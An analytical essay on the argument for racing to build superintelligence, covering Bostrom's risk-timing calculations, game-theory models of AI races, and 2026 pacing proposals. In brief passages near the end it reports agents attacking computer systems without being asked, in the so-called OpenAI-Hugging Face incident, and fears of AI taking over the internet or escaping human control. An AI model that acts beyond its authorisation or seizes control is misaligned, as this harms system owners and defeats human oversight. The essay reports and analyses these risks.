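Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarized Bostrom's paper in issue 445 of his AI research newsletter, *Import AI*, under the headline "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". Like the usual case for racing, the headline goes straight from a possible benefit to a decision. It does not mention who should build superintelligence or whether they should be first, so readers would need further premises to reach the race claim.

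In most of the summary, Clark reports the argument as Bostrom's, quoting him at length and using phrases such as "under this view". He also says critics might object that Bostrom's advice that any pause should come late is like telling someone to catch a falling knife, where it is painful to be early and disastrous to be late.

Some details point the other way. Another headline in the same issue begins with "Economist", so readers know whose opinion follows, but Clark gives no such label to "we should go for it". He also writes, without attribution, that thinking about people's differing life expectancies draws "you" to the view that every wasted moment increases human suffering. Since his company sells advanced AI, readers have some reason to wonder whether he agrees.

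The omissions are a bigger problem than the headline. Clark never mentions that Bostrom counts only people alive now, or that Bostrom declines to draw policy conclusions from the analysis alone. He quotes the line about harbors and berths but not the disclaimer just before it. He also repeats Bostrom's statement that "it becomes clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. The LessWrong copy has "becomes plausible" instead, though it is uncertain when Bostrom changed the wording. Clark is milder than Bostrom about risk, however. He says the project may be worth pursuing despite a "non-zero chance" of killing the species, whereas Bostrom argues that even high risks can be worth taking.

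This is best read as a report with a misleading headline. It is not a motte-and-bailey, because nobody challenges Clark and he does not retreat to a more modest claim. It does show how a conclusion can lose its conditions when someone else repeats it without them, much as the LessWrong commenter feared. It would become a motte-and-bailey if Clark answered criticism of the headline by saying he was only summarizing Bostrom, and then told policymakers that possible cures were reason enough to go ahead. He could also settle the question of endorsement by saying whether he agrees with the headline.

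### Amodei's denial

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei speaks for himself and partly replies to critics. He denies that Anthropic's race to the top means "rushing to build safe AI faster" than others can build unsafe AI. He says the company wants to set an example and use market pressure to get its rivals to follow it. A few paragraphs later, he writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

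Amodei's denial is about how Anthropic competes with other companies, and his later statement is about countries. He can consistently believe that Anthropic doesn't have to beat OpenAI and that democracies have to stay ahead of China, though the two statements may look like a switch when read side by side. He does hold a version of the race claim, however, and people who remember only the denial could miss it.

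Amodei also limits the bolder claim. According to Mowshowitz, he says that China can be restrained in other ways, that fear of China must be balanced against the need for safety, and that the existing advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz, who criticizes much of the essay, agrees with him on all three points. Someone using a motte-and-bailey would more likely withhold such limits until a critic asked for them.

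Shackel's substitution can also be applied to Amodei's claim that the race to the top "works better if you are the leading company". If we replace "race to the top" with his definition, the claim becomes that setting an example works better for the company in the lead. That still makes sense, so he isn't switching between meanings. But a company that wants others to follow its example has a reason to lead, and it can't lead for long without keeping up with its rivals' pace. Amodei has denied only that the strategy means rushing, and he could be right about that even if the strategy led Anthropic to rush.

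The two statements do not amount to a switch. They would be part of one if Anthropic regularly told critics that it only wanted to set an example, while telling investors that it needed more money to beat other American companies to superintelligence. Internal plans and investor pitches would be better evidence than another essay, because a company has to explain in them what it intends to do with the money.

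Mowshowitz makes a different complaint, that Amodei asserts the good outcome instead of arguing for it. He is most frustrated that Amodei's essays open with AI's great potential and with how well everything will turn out if everyone does their job. He thinks Amodei has to take this position, because Anthropic's strategy makes sense only if "operational excellence" and moderate caution can bring the risks down to an acceptable level. He grants that safeguards do solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, apart from the economic and social effects.

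Asserting something without enough support weakens an argument, but it is not a switch between claims. Amodei first says that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build" AI and by the societies that govern it. Few people would dispute this. By the end of the next paragraph he says that the right choices can make the risks "very small", which many people dispute. He would be using a motte-and-bailey if, when a critic asked how he knew this, he answered only that choices matter and then kept telling audiences that the risks could be very small.

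### OpenAI and the critics of AI

OpenAI's change of argument could be mistaken for a switch between the bold claim and the modest one. Its founders wanted their lab to be first, and by December 2024 the company was arguing for American leadership. National leadership may be easier to defend in public than one company's ambition to be first, but it isn't a weaker form of that ambition, because the United States could lead without OpenAI being first.

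These statements show that OpenAI added a new argument or replaced an old one. To prove that it switches between the two claims, a critic would need to find the company answering objections to its speed by talking about American leadership, then citing American leadership to justify getting ahead of other American companies. Statements to Congress and to investors from the same few months would be a good place to look.

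People who oppose building superintelligence can make the same kind of switch. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has no exceptions. But Bostrom notes in a footnote that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favor building superintelligence eventually, presumably after a very long delay. He says they propose a treaty of unlimited duration and suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help the world through the transition safely. If Bostrom has understood them correctly, they believe something narrower than the title, more like "everyone dies if anyone builds it before people know how".

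That claim is more modest and much easier to defend. It would support a long ban with conditions for ending it, but not a permanent one. A treaty of unlimited duration could be either kind of ban, since governments can end such a treaty when circumstances change.

The title and the longer view do not prove a motte-and-bailey. Titles are short, and authors often qualify them inside the book. Suppose someone objected that nobody can know what future engineers will manage. Yudkowsky and Soares would be switching if they replied that they meant only engineers working with today's knowledge, and later argued for a permanent ban because nobody could ever succeed. To show that they switched, a critic would have to cite both statements, in that order.

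Developers can also make their case easier by arguing against weak opponents. Amodei describes one theory about AI's motives as the intellectual basis for predictions that AI will "inevitably" destroy humanity. Häggström calls the word "unwarranted and uncharitable". The word is close to the view of Yudkowsky and Soares, who, according to Bostrom, regard disaster as almost certain, but it is unfair to people who think only that disaster is likely, or likely enough to justify waiting. Even if Amodei refuted the prediction of certain doom, he would still have to answer these people.

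### What a proven switch would show

Shackel writes that diagnosing a philosophical doctrine as a motte-and-bailey is "invariably fatal" to it. The blog post *a motte and bailey ambiguity* (2016) cites this as an example of his stronger claims and says that some obscurities in his discussion complicate those claims. "Invariably fatal" would certainly be too strong if applied to the race claim.

Proving that a speaker switched claims shows only that they haven't defended the bold one. In the invented example, everything the executive said about cancer supported the hope of curing it, but none of it supported the claim that this company has to be first. The investors still have no reason to believe that claim, though another speaker might give them one. Whether the company's rivals are careless, and whether anybody could stop them, doesn't depend on how the executive answered a journalist.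 It would therefore also be a mistake to conclude that the race claim is false because the executive argued for it badly. Likewise, catching an opponent of AI in a switch would not make racing any safer.

Proof that a speaker switches between the two claims gives listeners a reason to trust that speaker less. This hardly matters for some of the premises, because outsiders can test a rival company's products to find out how close it is. They depend much more on a company's own word about how carefully it works in private and whether it would stop if the danger became too great. If its chief executive habitually defends one claim and acts on another, outsiders should want evidence on those two points from somebody else.

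## Working out how much risk the upside can justify

Someone may defend the race claim openly, without retreating to the conditional claim, by arguing that the benefits are so large that they justify a dangerous race. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the most thorough calculation in favor of moving soon, and it counts only the interests of people now alive.

### Launching now or never

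Bostrom starts with a world that must either launch superintelligence today or give it up forever. He assumes the average person would live another 40 years without it, roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). He supposes that with it, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that constant risk, people would live about 1,400 more years on average.

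If a launch kills everyone with probability x, the average person can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 more years. That is more than 40 years whenever

x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

Most of this result comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, perhaps because it could not stop aging, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Bostrom also considers a life that is better as well as longer. If each year after the launch were worth two of today's, the limit would rise to 98.6% in the 1,400-year case and 67% in the 20-year case.

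The calculation gives the thousandth extra year the same weight as the first. Few people think that way, and Bostrom notes that few would toss a coin to double their remaining lifespan or die at once. He also tries discounting, which gives later years less weight. Under his formulas, a discount of 3% a year lowers the limit from 97% to about 44%, because the later centuries count for almost nothing.

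### When waiting makes a launch safer

The timing model adds the option of launching later. Safety researchers cut the catastrophe risk by a fixed percentage each year, while people go on dying of other causes at 2.5% a year, the constant rate that gives an average of 40 more years. Waiting pays as long as the year's fall in catastrophe risk saves more expected life than the year's ordinary deaths cost. Bostrom's formula for the best date amounts to launching once the remaining risk has fallen to

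(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (2.5%), m₁ is the rate after it (0.07%), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If nobody makes any progress on safety, r is zero and the limit is 97% again. If researchers cut the risk by 10% a year, the limit drops to about 19%. The hoped-for lifespan is 1,400 years in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the fact that waiting now does some good.

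A larger upside barely raises this second limit. If a successful launch made people immortal, m₁ would be zero and the limit would rise only from 18.6% to 19.2%. The 97% figure therefore applies only if waiting can never make the technology safer.

Bostrom gives these as the best delays for a range of starting risks:

| Yearly cut in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
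| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best delay is longest when progress in reducing risk is moderate, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it nearly useless. (For a starting risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, Bostrom's table lists a best delay of 14.3 years, but his formula gives about 31.) The best delay also depends heavily on how much people care about the distant future. For a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, adding a 3% discount rate raises it from zero to 29 years.

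Bostrom's constant 2.5% death rate makes short delays look more harmful than they are, because real death rates start low and climb as people age. He says that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. If we put 0.75% into the formula and keep the 10% yearly cut in risk, the limit for launching today falls from about 19% to about 6%. The limit would rise again during a long wait, as the people now alive grew older.

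### Moving fast and then pausing

Bostrom's practical advice comes from a more elaborate version, in which safety work goes faster once AGI exists. He expects researchers to learn more from the real system than from its weaker predecessors, and to use it to help them. He assumes they cut the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI arrives, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on.

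Suppose AGI is five years away, the starting risk is 20% and safety work cuts it by 5% a year until AGI arrives. The best pause before deployment is about nine months. If people could speed up development, the best plan would be to build AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then deploy it. This is the reasoning behind moving quickly toward AGI and slowing down before deployment.

Many of the recommended pauses in this version end at 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, exactly when Bostrom assumed safety work would slow down. His reasons for expecting a burst of progress are plausible, but he has no measurements of it. If the burst were small, there would be less reason to hurry toward it.

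The advice also requires somebody to be able to pause. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading developer using its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he notes that it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months. A company three months ahead can't pause alone for nine months and still be ahead. In a close race, a company could follow the first half of Bostrom's advice and then be unable to pause.

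He also sees dangers in government-imposed pauses. Work could move to less scrupulous developers, or a temporary halt could become permanent. These dangers, which he says depend on who imposes the pause and how, are reasons to design it carefully.

The case for speed is also weaker if people can get much of the medical benefit without superintelligence. Bostrom imagines we learn that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years, even without AGI. It might then make sense to wait 50 years before launching AGI, since most people now alive could expect to live that long. So anyone who expects today's kind of AI to produce major cures soon has less reason to rush to build something more dangerous.

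Bostrom leaves the question of who leads AGI development outside the paper's scope. His calculations are about when humanity as a whole should launch AGI, and they don't favor one builder over another.

### Counting future generations

The results change completely if we also count people who do not exist yet. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives humanity could support by settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. Even on his most cautious assumptions, each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives, which looks like an overwhelming reason to hurry.

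Bostrom concluded that lowering extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying space settlement by more than ten million years. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of it, the same expected loss as one extra percentage point of extinction risk. People could realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades. On this view, someone who wants the greatest total well-being should always choose safety when it conflicts with speed.

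The 2026 paper quantifies a trade-off that Bostrom had already described in a short section of *Astronomical Waste*. He said there that someone who cares mainly about existing people should put more weight on speed, and should balance the risk that those people die of old age against the risk that everyone dies at once. The two papers reach different conclusions because they start from different answers to the moral question of who counts, which better forecasts of AI would not settle.

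If future generations get most of the weight, a company can still be justified in entering the race, but only if its entry lowers the overall risk, however many years sooner it brings the benefits.

### Who agreed to the risk

Häggström objects that nobody has asked the people whose lives are at stake. He thinks a developer should have informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population before taking the most momentous action in human history. He doesn't require unanimous consent, since that would amount to a complete ban. He complains that Bostrom says "not a word about consent". He also doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like the risks in the tables in exchange for a thousand years of life.

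Bostrom compares developing AI to surgery, but patients normally decide whether to have an operation. When a commenter on LessWrong objected that the paper ignored the patient's wishes, Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that someone else can still help by analyzing the options. He added that the processes that decide what happens with AI will probably not be "maximally legitimate", so it is useful to know which way to nudge them. This is a good reason to do the calculation, but it doesn't give a company permission to act on the result.

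Bostrom doesn't offer 97% as an acceptable risk either, and he apparently grants that the simple model ignores how gains and losses fall on different people, which is a large omission. He says in a footnote that the risk can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. By life expectancy alone, a 97% chance that everyone dies is therefore no worse than certain death for 97% of people and 1,400 years each for the survivors, but hardly anyone would let a company choose the second option.

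Requiring consent is also difficult, because people who never agreed to wait would die during the delay. As Bostrom points out, the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch, while healthy and comfortable people can afford to wait. Whichever side won a worldwide vote would be gambling with the lives of the other. Still, Häggström's objection holds at much lower risks than those in Bostrom's tables. A company that puts its own catastrophe risk at 15% would be imposing that risk on eight billion people, and a rival's readiness to impose 30% does not mean those people have agreed to 15%.

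### The numbers for a race

In an earlier example, a careful company's entry raised the overall risk because it made everyone hurry. To find the point at which this happens, suppose a company believes that the catastrophe risk is 15% if it builds superintelligence first and 30% if a rival does. If it enters the race, it has a 25% chance of being first. These figures are only for illustration. If the company stays out, the risk is 30%. If it enters, the risk is

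0.25 × 15% + 0.75 × 30% = 26.25%.

Entering lowers the risk by 3.75 percentage points, a quarter of the 15 that separate the two builders.

If the company's entry also adds five points to every builder's risk, the calculation becomes

0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 35% = 31.25%,

and the company should have stayed out. Entry breaks even when the added risk equals the company's chance of being first multiplied by its safety margin over its rival. Here that is 0.25 × 15, or 3.75 points. With other figures, the added risk that cancels the benefit is:

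| Chance of being first | Safety margin of 15 points | Safety margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 25% | 3.75 points | 1.25 points |
| 50% | 7.5 points | 2.5 points |

A company can try to improve its position by becoming more likely to win, but it may lose part of its safety margin in the process. If it doubles its chance of being first from 25% to 50% but halves its margin from 15 points to 7.5, the chance multiplied by the margin is still 3.75 points.

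Bostrom's timing model can convert percentage points of risk into time. Suppose safety work cuts every builder's risk by 10% a year. The company's entry then does more harm than good if it brings superintelligence forward by more than about 15 months, because whoever wins will have had less time to prepare. If safety work cuts the risk by 50% a year, the threshold falls to ten weeks. How much one more company speeds up its rivals is an empirical question.

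### Why the size of the upside cancels

The calculation so far has left out benefits. Let V be the value of success, and count catastrophe as zero. Staying out is worth 0.70 × V. Entering is worth 0.7375 × V if it makes nobody hurry and 0.6875 × V if it adds the five points of risk. The order of these three values is the same whether V is a cure for one kind of cancer or a thousand years of healthy life for everyone.

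If someone will build the technology at about the same time whether or not a given developer races, and success is worth the same whoever builds it, then the size of the upside doesn't favor either racing or holding back. A bigger upside does make it more important to choose correctly.

Supporters of racing can reply that success would be worth more in some hands than in others. This is a strong reply, because even a small difference can justify entering. In the version where entry adds five percentage points to everyone's risk, entering is still the better choice if a rival's success would be worth less than about 94% of the company's own. People who want democracies to beat China can make this argument more easily than one American company can make it against another.

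### If nobody else might build it

The upside also matters if the company's entry could determine whether anyone builds superintelligence at all. Suppose there is a 20% chance that nobody will build it unless this company enters, and ignore the effect of rushing.

| | Catastrophe | Success | Nobody builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 24% | 56% | 20% |
| Enter | 26.25% | 73.75% | 0% |

Entering the race now raises the risk of catastrophe by 2.25 percentage points and the chance of success by 17.75. Whether the gain outweighs the added risk depends on what happens later if nobody builds.

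If staying out of the race meant losing the technology forever, Bostrom's figures for people now alive would strongly favor entering, which gives them about 1,033 expected years, compared with 792 for staying out. If staying out only delayed the technology, the extra time might make it safer. The overall risks are equal when the later attempt carries an 11.25% risk, and below that, staying out gives a better chance of eventual success.

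People can agree on all these figures and still disagree about what to do. Suppose the later attempt comes after ten years and carries a 5% risk. Staying out then has a total risk of 25%, compared with 26.25% for entering, so someone who gives future generations most of the weight should stay out. In Bostrom's model, entering is still better for people now alive, with about 1,033 expected years compared with 993 for staying out, because more than a fifth of them would die during a ten-year wait. If his 2.5% annual death rate is replaced with today's world rate, the two options are almost equal.

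### How such estimates mislead

The company in the example estimated its own risk. Its founders probably would not have started it unless they thought they would be safer than others, so the people making this estimate tend to be those most likely to err in their own favor. Suppose four companies each put their own risk at 15% and everyone else's at 30%. At least three must be wrong, yet each would conclude that it should enter. If the true risk is 30% for all of them, no company's entry reduces the risk, and any added hurry increases it.

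Estimates from outside the companies are not much firmer. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models a race between two countries, uses a 15% risk of catastrophe and calls it "empirically grounded" in surveys of AI researchers. Of more than 2,700 researchers surveyed, between 38% and 51.4% saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on this scale, and earlier surveys put the chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31%. The 15% figure doesn't clearly follow from these numbers, because the share of people who give at least 10% isn't an average of what they believe, and a bad outcome need not be a catastrophe. The researchers were also judging AI in general, so their answers are little help in estimating how much safer one company would be than another.

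A precise answer can be misleading because the inputs are so uncertain. If the company's safety margin could be between 0 and 20 points, and the risk added by its entry between 0 and 10, the effect of entering could range from a 5-point fall in risk to a 10-point rise. Bostrom advises readers of his own paper against "fixating too much on all the specific numbers", and that advice applies here too. The arithmetic is more useful for finding which number a person's conclusion depends on.

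The example also assumes that the first system built determines the outcome. If the rival still builds its own, the world has to survive both. With independent risks of 15% and 30%, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 40.5%, which is higher than the 30% risk if the rival builds alone. Supporters of racing would answer that the first system could help defend against the second. They may be right, but the total risk would then depend on how good those defenses are, which the 15% figure doesn't measure.

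A new company also doesn't necessarily take its chance of winning from the most dangerous competitor. The 30% might be an average over several rivals. If the newcomer mostly draws researchers and customers away from the safest of them, whose risk is 20%, its entry lowers the overall risk by about 1.25 percentage points instead of 3.75. A careful company might well attract people who would otherwise have worked for the next most careful one.

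Finally, the company compared entering only with staying out. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models other possibilities, including a pause that both sides observe. Under its baseline assumptions, the chance of global catastrophe is 80% with racing, 29% with a well-timed pause by the leader alone, and 6.7% with a 24-month mutual pause. These figures are also sensitive to the assumptions. If the takeoff, the period of very rapid AI progress, lasts 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the risk with the same mutual pause rises to 26.1%. Racing is the most dangerous of the three options in both versions.

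An option like this can change the answer even if it is unlikely to succeed. In the example of the invented company, suppose an international agreement would bring the risk down to 10%, but the company's entry would make the agreement impossible. Staying out is then safer as long as the agreement would otherwise have more than about a 19% chance.

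## Checking whether the race can be avoided

An international agreement can make racing the worse choice only if governments and companies can reach one. Most people who argue for racing think that's impossible. They say that someone will build advanced AI soon whatever we do, and that there is no better option than racing. They often describe the race as a trap in which both sides would like to slow down but neither can safely do so alone. We can check that description with game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose.

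### The game behind the race claim

The table below gives the scores that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute to supporters of a race. Each cell lists our score first and the rival's second.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| We race | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

The race is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer mutual restraint. Talking doesn't solve this, because each side would gain by promising to hold back and then racing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the American AI companies, each of which would fall behind if it slowed down alone.

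The two philosophers think three of the scores are wrong. They lower the score for both sides racing from 2 to 1, because haste makes safety research less useful. Much of that research tests whether a system is too dangerous to build or release, and a developer who can't stop because of the race gains little from knowing the answer. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers also have only half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma after this change, because each side does better by racing than by holding back, whatever its rival does.

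They also lower the score for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not dominate anyone. A small lead might not be enough, and a large one would be hard to keep. AI companies can't yet stop the best-equipped state hackers from stealing their models, and a government that feared defeat could sabotage or bomb a data center. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, the leader could pull far ahead, but it would also be more likely to lose control of its own systems, and then no country would have the advantage.

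At this point Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the best reply to anything the rival does. This is true only in the strict sense that racing now ties with holding back if the rival holds back. Racing still scores higher if the rival races, so a player with any doubt about the rival would race. Their conclusion therefore depends on the last change, which raises the score for mutual restraint from 3 to 5. They argue that cooperation would reduce the dangers of AI and perhaps the danger of war.

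| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| We race | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now each side's best choice is to do whatever its rival does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Both sides would prefer that neither races, but each will race if it expects the other to.

In a prisoner's dilemma, it makes no difference what we learn about the rival's intentions, because we should race anyway. In a stag hunt, those intentions decide the matter. Taking the scores at face value, holding back is better once we think there is more than a one-in-three chance that the rival will too. (Since only the order of the scores matters, the one-in-three figure is just an illustration.)

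### How racing makes a rival race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country's conduct affects whether a race can be avoided. When one country races, its rival has more reason to fear domination and to conclude that mutual restraint is hopeless. A government that races because it expects a race can therefore cause one.

In 2025 they did not think a race to AGI had begun. Governments were investing fairly little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between laboratories and countries, and many developers published their best models for anyone to download. Those observations predate this year's rapid progress, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, from October 2026, similarly says that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". It also quotes Donald Trump as proclaiming, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" That statement gives Chinese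 officials less reason to count on American restraint.

The paper adds that if the United States starts a race, it could lose, or the race could lead to war. Taiwan produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips, and a government that thought its rival was about to gain a permanent advantage might risk a great deal to prevent it.

One way to stop a rival without racing is to threaten its projects. Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors have proposed "mutually assured AI malfunction", in which great powers would sabotage any rival's attempt to build superintelligence, so that none of them tries. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure about this proposal. It could buy time, but if AI projects became too secure to hack, the only threat left would be a missile strike. Better algorithms might also one day let developers do without the giant data centers that make easy targets. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum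 are more confident in agreements with inspections and penalties, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated during the Cold War.

They leave open whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what. Their final table suggests that it should, since 1 is better than 0. But they add in a footnote that human extinction may be much worse than living under a rival's domination. If so, joining the race could be worse than letting the rival win. Supporters of racing would reply that the rival's project already creates most of the danger, so joining in adds little.

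### A model in which the danger does not deter anyone

David Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, turns that reply into mathematics. Two players compete to deploy AGI. The one that deploys first is the leader, and the other is the follower. AGI is worth V if it is safe, which has probability π, and otherwise each player suffers a loss of D. The leader also pays a cost I, and the follower gets a share S of the prize. Their expected payoffs are

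leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The term for catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. The player's decision therefore doesn't depend on how bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose AGI has a 70% chance of being safe and the leader gets all of its value. Deploying it lowers the leader's payoff by 1, and a catastrophe lowers each player's by 100. Leading is then better than following if AGI is worth more than about 1.4, but the leader can expect to gain only if it is worth more than about 44. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". If AGI is worth 20, for example, the leader's expected payoff is −17 and the follower's is −30, so each player tries to go first even though both expect to lose. Doubling the loss from a catastrophe makes the region larger, because the upper limit rises to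 about 87 while the lower one stays the same.

This result depends on comparing leading only with following. If nobody deployed AGI, both players would get zero, which is much better than −17. Tan deliberately leaves out that outcome because he is modeling a race already under way, in which the opponent's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". Citing the model to prove that the race is inevitable is therefore circular.

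Tan contrasts his work with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that starts earlier, when both players can still choose whether to race. They found that mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a catastrophe outweighs the advantage of being first. The two models differ more in whether the players can still avoid a race than in their assumptions about human behavior.

The harm from a catastrophe also drops out of the comparison only if a catastrophe is equally likely whoever deploys. Suppose that when we hold back, the rival feels less pressure, takes more time and raises its chance of safety from 70% to 75%. With AGI worth 20, leading still brings us a net gain of 13, but it now makes a catastrophe five percentage points more likely than holding back does. If the harm to us from a catastrophe is greater than 260, we should hold back. A large enough catastrophe therefore deters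 racing, provided that our restraint makes the rival even slightly safer.

Differences in safety can also encourage racing. In what Tan calls the "Saviour's Trap", each player believes its own system would be safer than the other's, so each has a reason to deploy first. Suppose we think our system has an 80% chance of being safe and the rival's has 70%, with the other figures as before. We should then deploy first even if our system is worth nothing, because we expect to lose 21 by deploying and 30 by letting the rival go ahead. The more a player fears AI, the stronger this reason becomes. This is the race claim in its purest form. Tan gives Amodei, Altman and Musk as examples.

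Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work, because they leave the payoffs unchanged. He would rather share the prize so that players fear coming second less, but the share would have to be large. With the same figures, promising the follower a quarter of the prize raises the point at which players start to rush only from 1.4 to 2.9. The follower would need about 49% of the prize for both players to wait until deployment is worthwhile for them jointly.

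He thinks inspections would help while both sides are far from AGI, since each could see that it had time to be careful. When AGI is near, inspections could do harm, because a side that sees it is about to lose may rush out an unsafe system. This is a good reason to agree on how to share the benefits before anyone is close.

### Whether democracies or machines would win

Amodei's "entente" of democracies would share the benefits of AI only with its members, so a country outside it would still have good reason to fear coming second. Amodei hopes the coalition would become so strong that its opponents would prefer to join. That could happen, but until it did, those opponents would be racing the coalition or looking for ways to sabotage it.

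Tegmark answered the proposal in October 2024. He argued that if the United States and China race to superintelligence, both will lose control to the machines, because nobody knows how to control something so much more capable than people. The first country to build it would lose control sooner rather than gain a weapon. He wanted each government to set safety standards for its own companies instead, which it could do out of self-interest and without trusting the other.

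The developers answer that holding back could let a dictatorship control the future. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that Altman and Amodei both say a more democratic world depends on democracies building powerful AI first. A government with powerful AI could watch everyone, and would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and workers who might turn against it. Amodei also believes that people can build AI safely, so he rejects Tegmark's premise.

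They disagree mostly about how likely the builder of superintelligence is to keep control of it. If the chance is 90%, it matters a great deal who builds it, and Amodei has a strong case for wanting a democracy to lead. If the chance is 10%, it hardly matters who builds it, and the United States and China have the same reason to stop.

Speakers who cite China often combine two fears that call for different policies. One is that a careless Chinese project would lose control of its AI. That would harm the Chinese government too, so it has its own reason to want an agreement. The other is that the Chinese government would keep control of its AI and use it to dominate others. In that case it might well gain from cheating, so an agreement would need strict inspections and heavy penalties.

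Amodei returned to the idea of a coalition in June 2026. By then Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found so many ways to attack computer systems that Amodei thought it had proved "beyond doubt" that AI models were strategically important tools. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that the dangers he describes don't stop at the coalition's borders. A biological weapon would kill people whatever their government's alliances, and a closed group would struggle to inspect countries it had shut out. This is a good objection to relying on the coalition alone, but it doesn't show that democracies should avoid working together first, since a treaty among a few countries can later take in more.

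### What happened in 2026

In late July, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" as AI takes over more of its own development.

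The statement had 1,171 signatures on July 29, and the programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 a few days later. The signers included Amodei, Clark, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for tools to use in the future, not for anyone to slow down yet.

The signatories say that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. That fits both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, because in both games the players would rather all hold back than all race. It weakens the claim that no one in the race wants a way out, but it doesn't show whether they would keep an agreement if they could gain by breaking it.

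In September, Amodei went further with a three-step plan. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He calls this the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

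Under the plan, each frontier company would first give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, so that the evaluators can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. In his November essay, Amodei also asks the United States to keep its export controls on China while it negotiates.

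This plan deals with part of the problem that the game models describe. The evaluators could make promises between companies believable, which matters a lot in a stag hunt. But they don't change what a company would gain by racing, and nobody has proposed sending them into Chinese laboratories on the same terms. Keeping the export controls also makes the plan look less cooperative to Beijing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a racing country as one that refuses to slow itself down and tries to slow its competitors. Amodei no longer refuses to slow down, but he still wants to slow China.

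Other developers supported his call to slow down, while policymakers were divided, according to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. OpenAI had already called for an international body in June. A September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) urged the companies to negotiate a pacing framework at once, without waiting for governments, and to let third parties verify it.

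Competition law makes it difficult for AI companies to agree to slow down. Courts are suspicious when rivals agree to limit what they produce, since companies have often used such agreements to raise prices, and a pact to release weaker models or delay releases could look similar. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. But this is a weak reason to call a slowdown impossible, because Congress could permit a narrow agreement, or make one unnecessary by imposing the same limit on every company.

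The White House chose a looser approach. On September 29, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei is more positive and says the accord recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Neither description suggests that the accord limits the speed of AI development.

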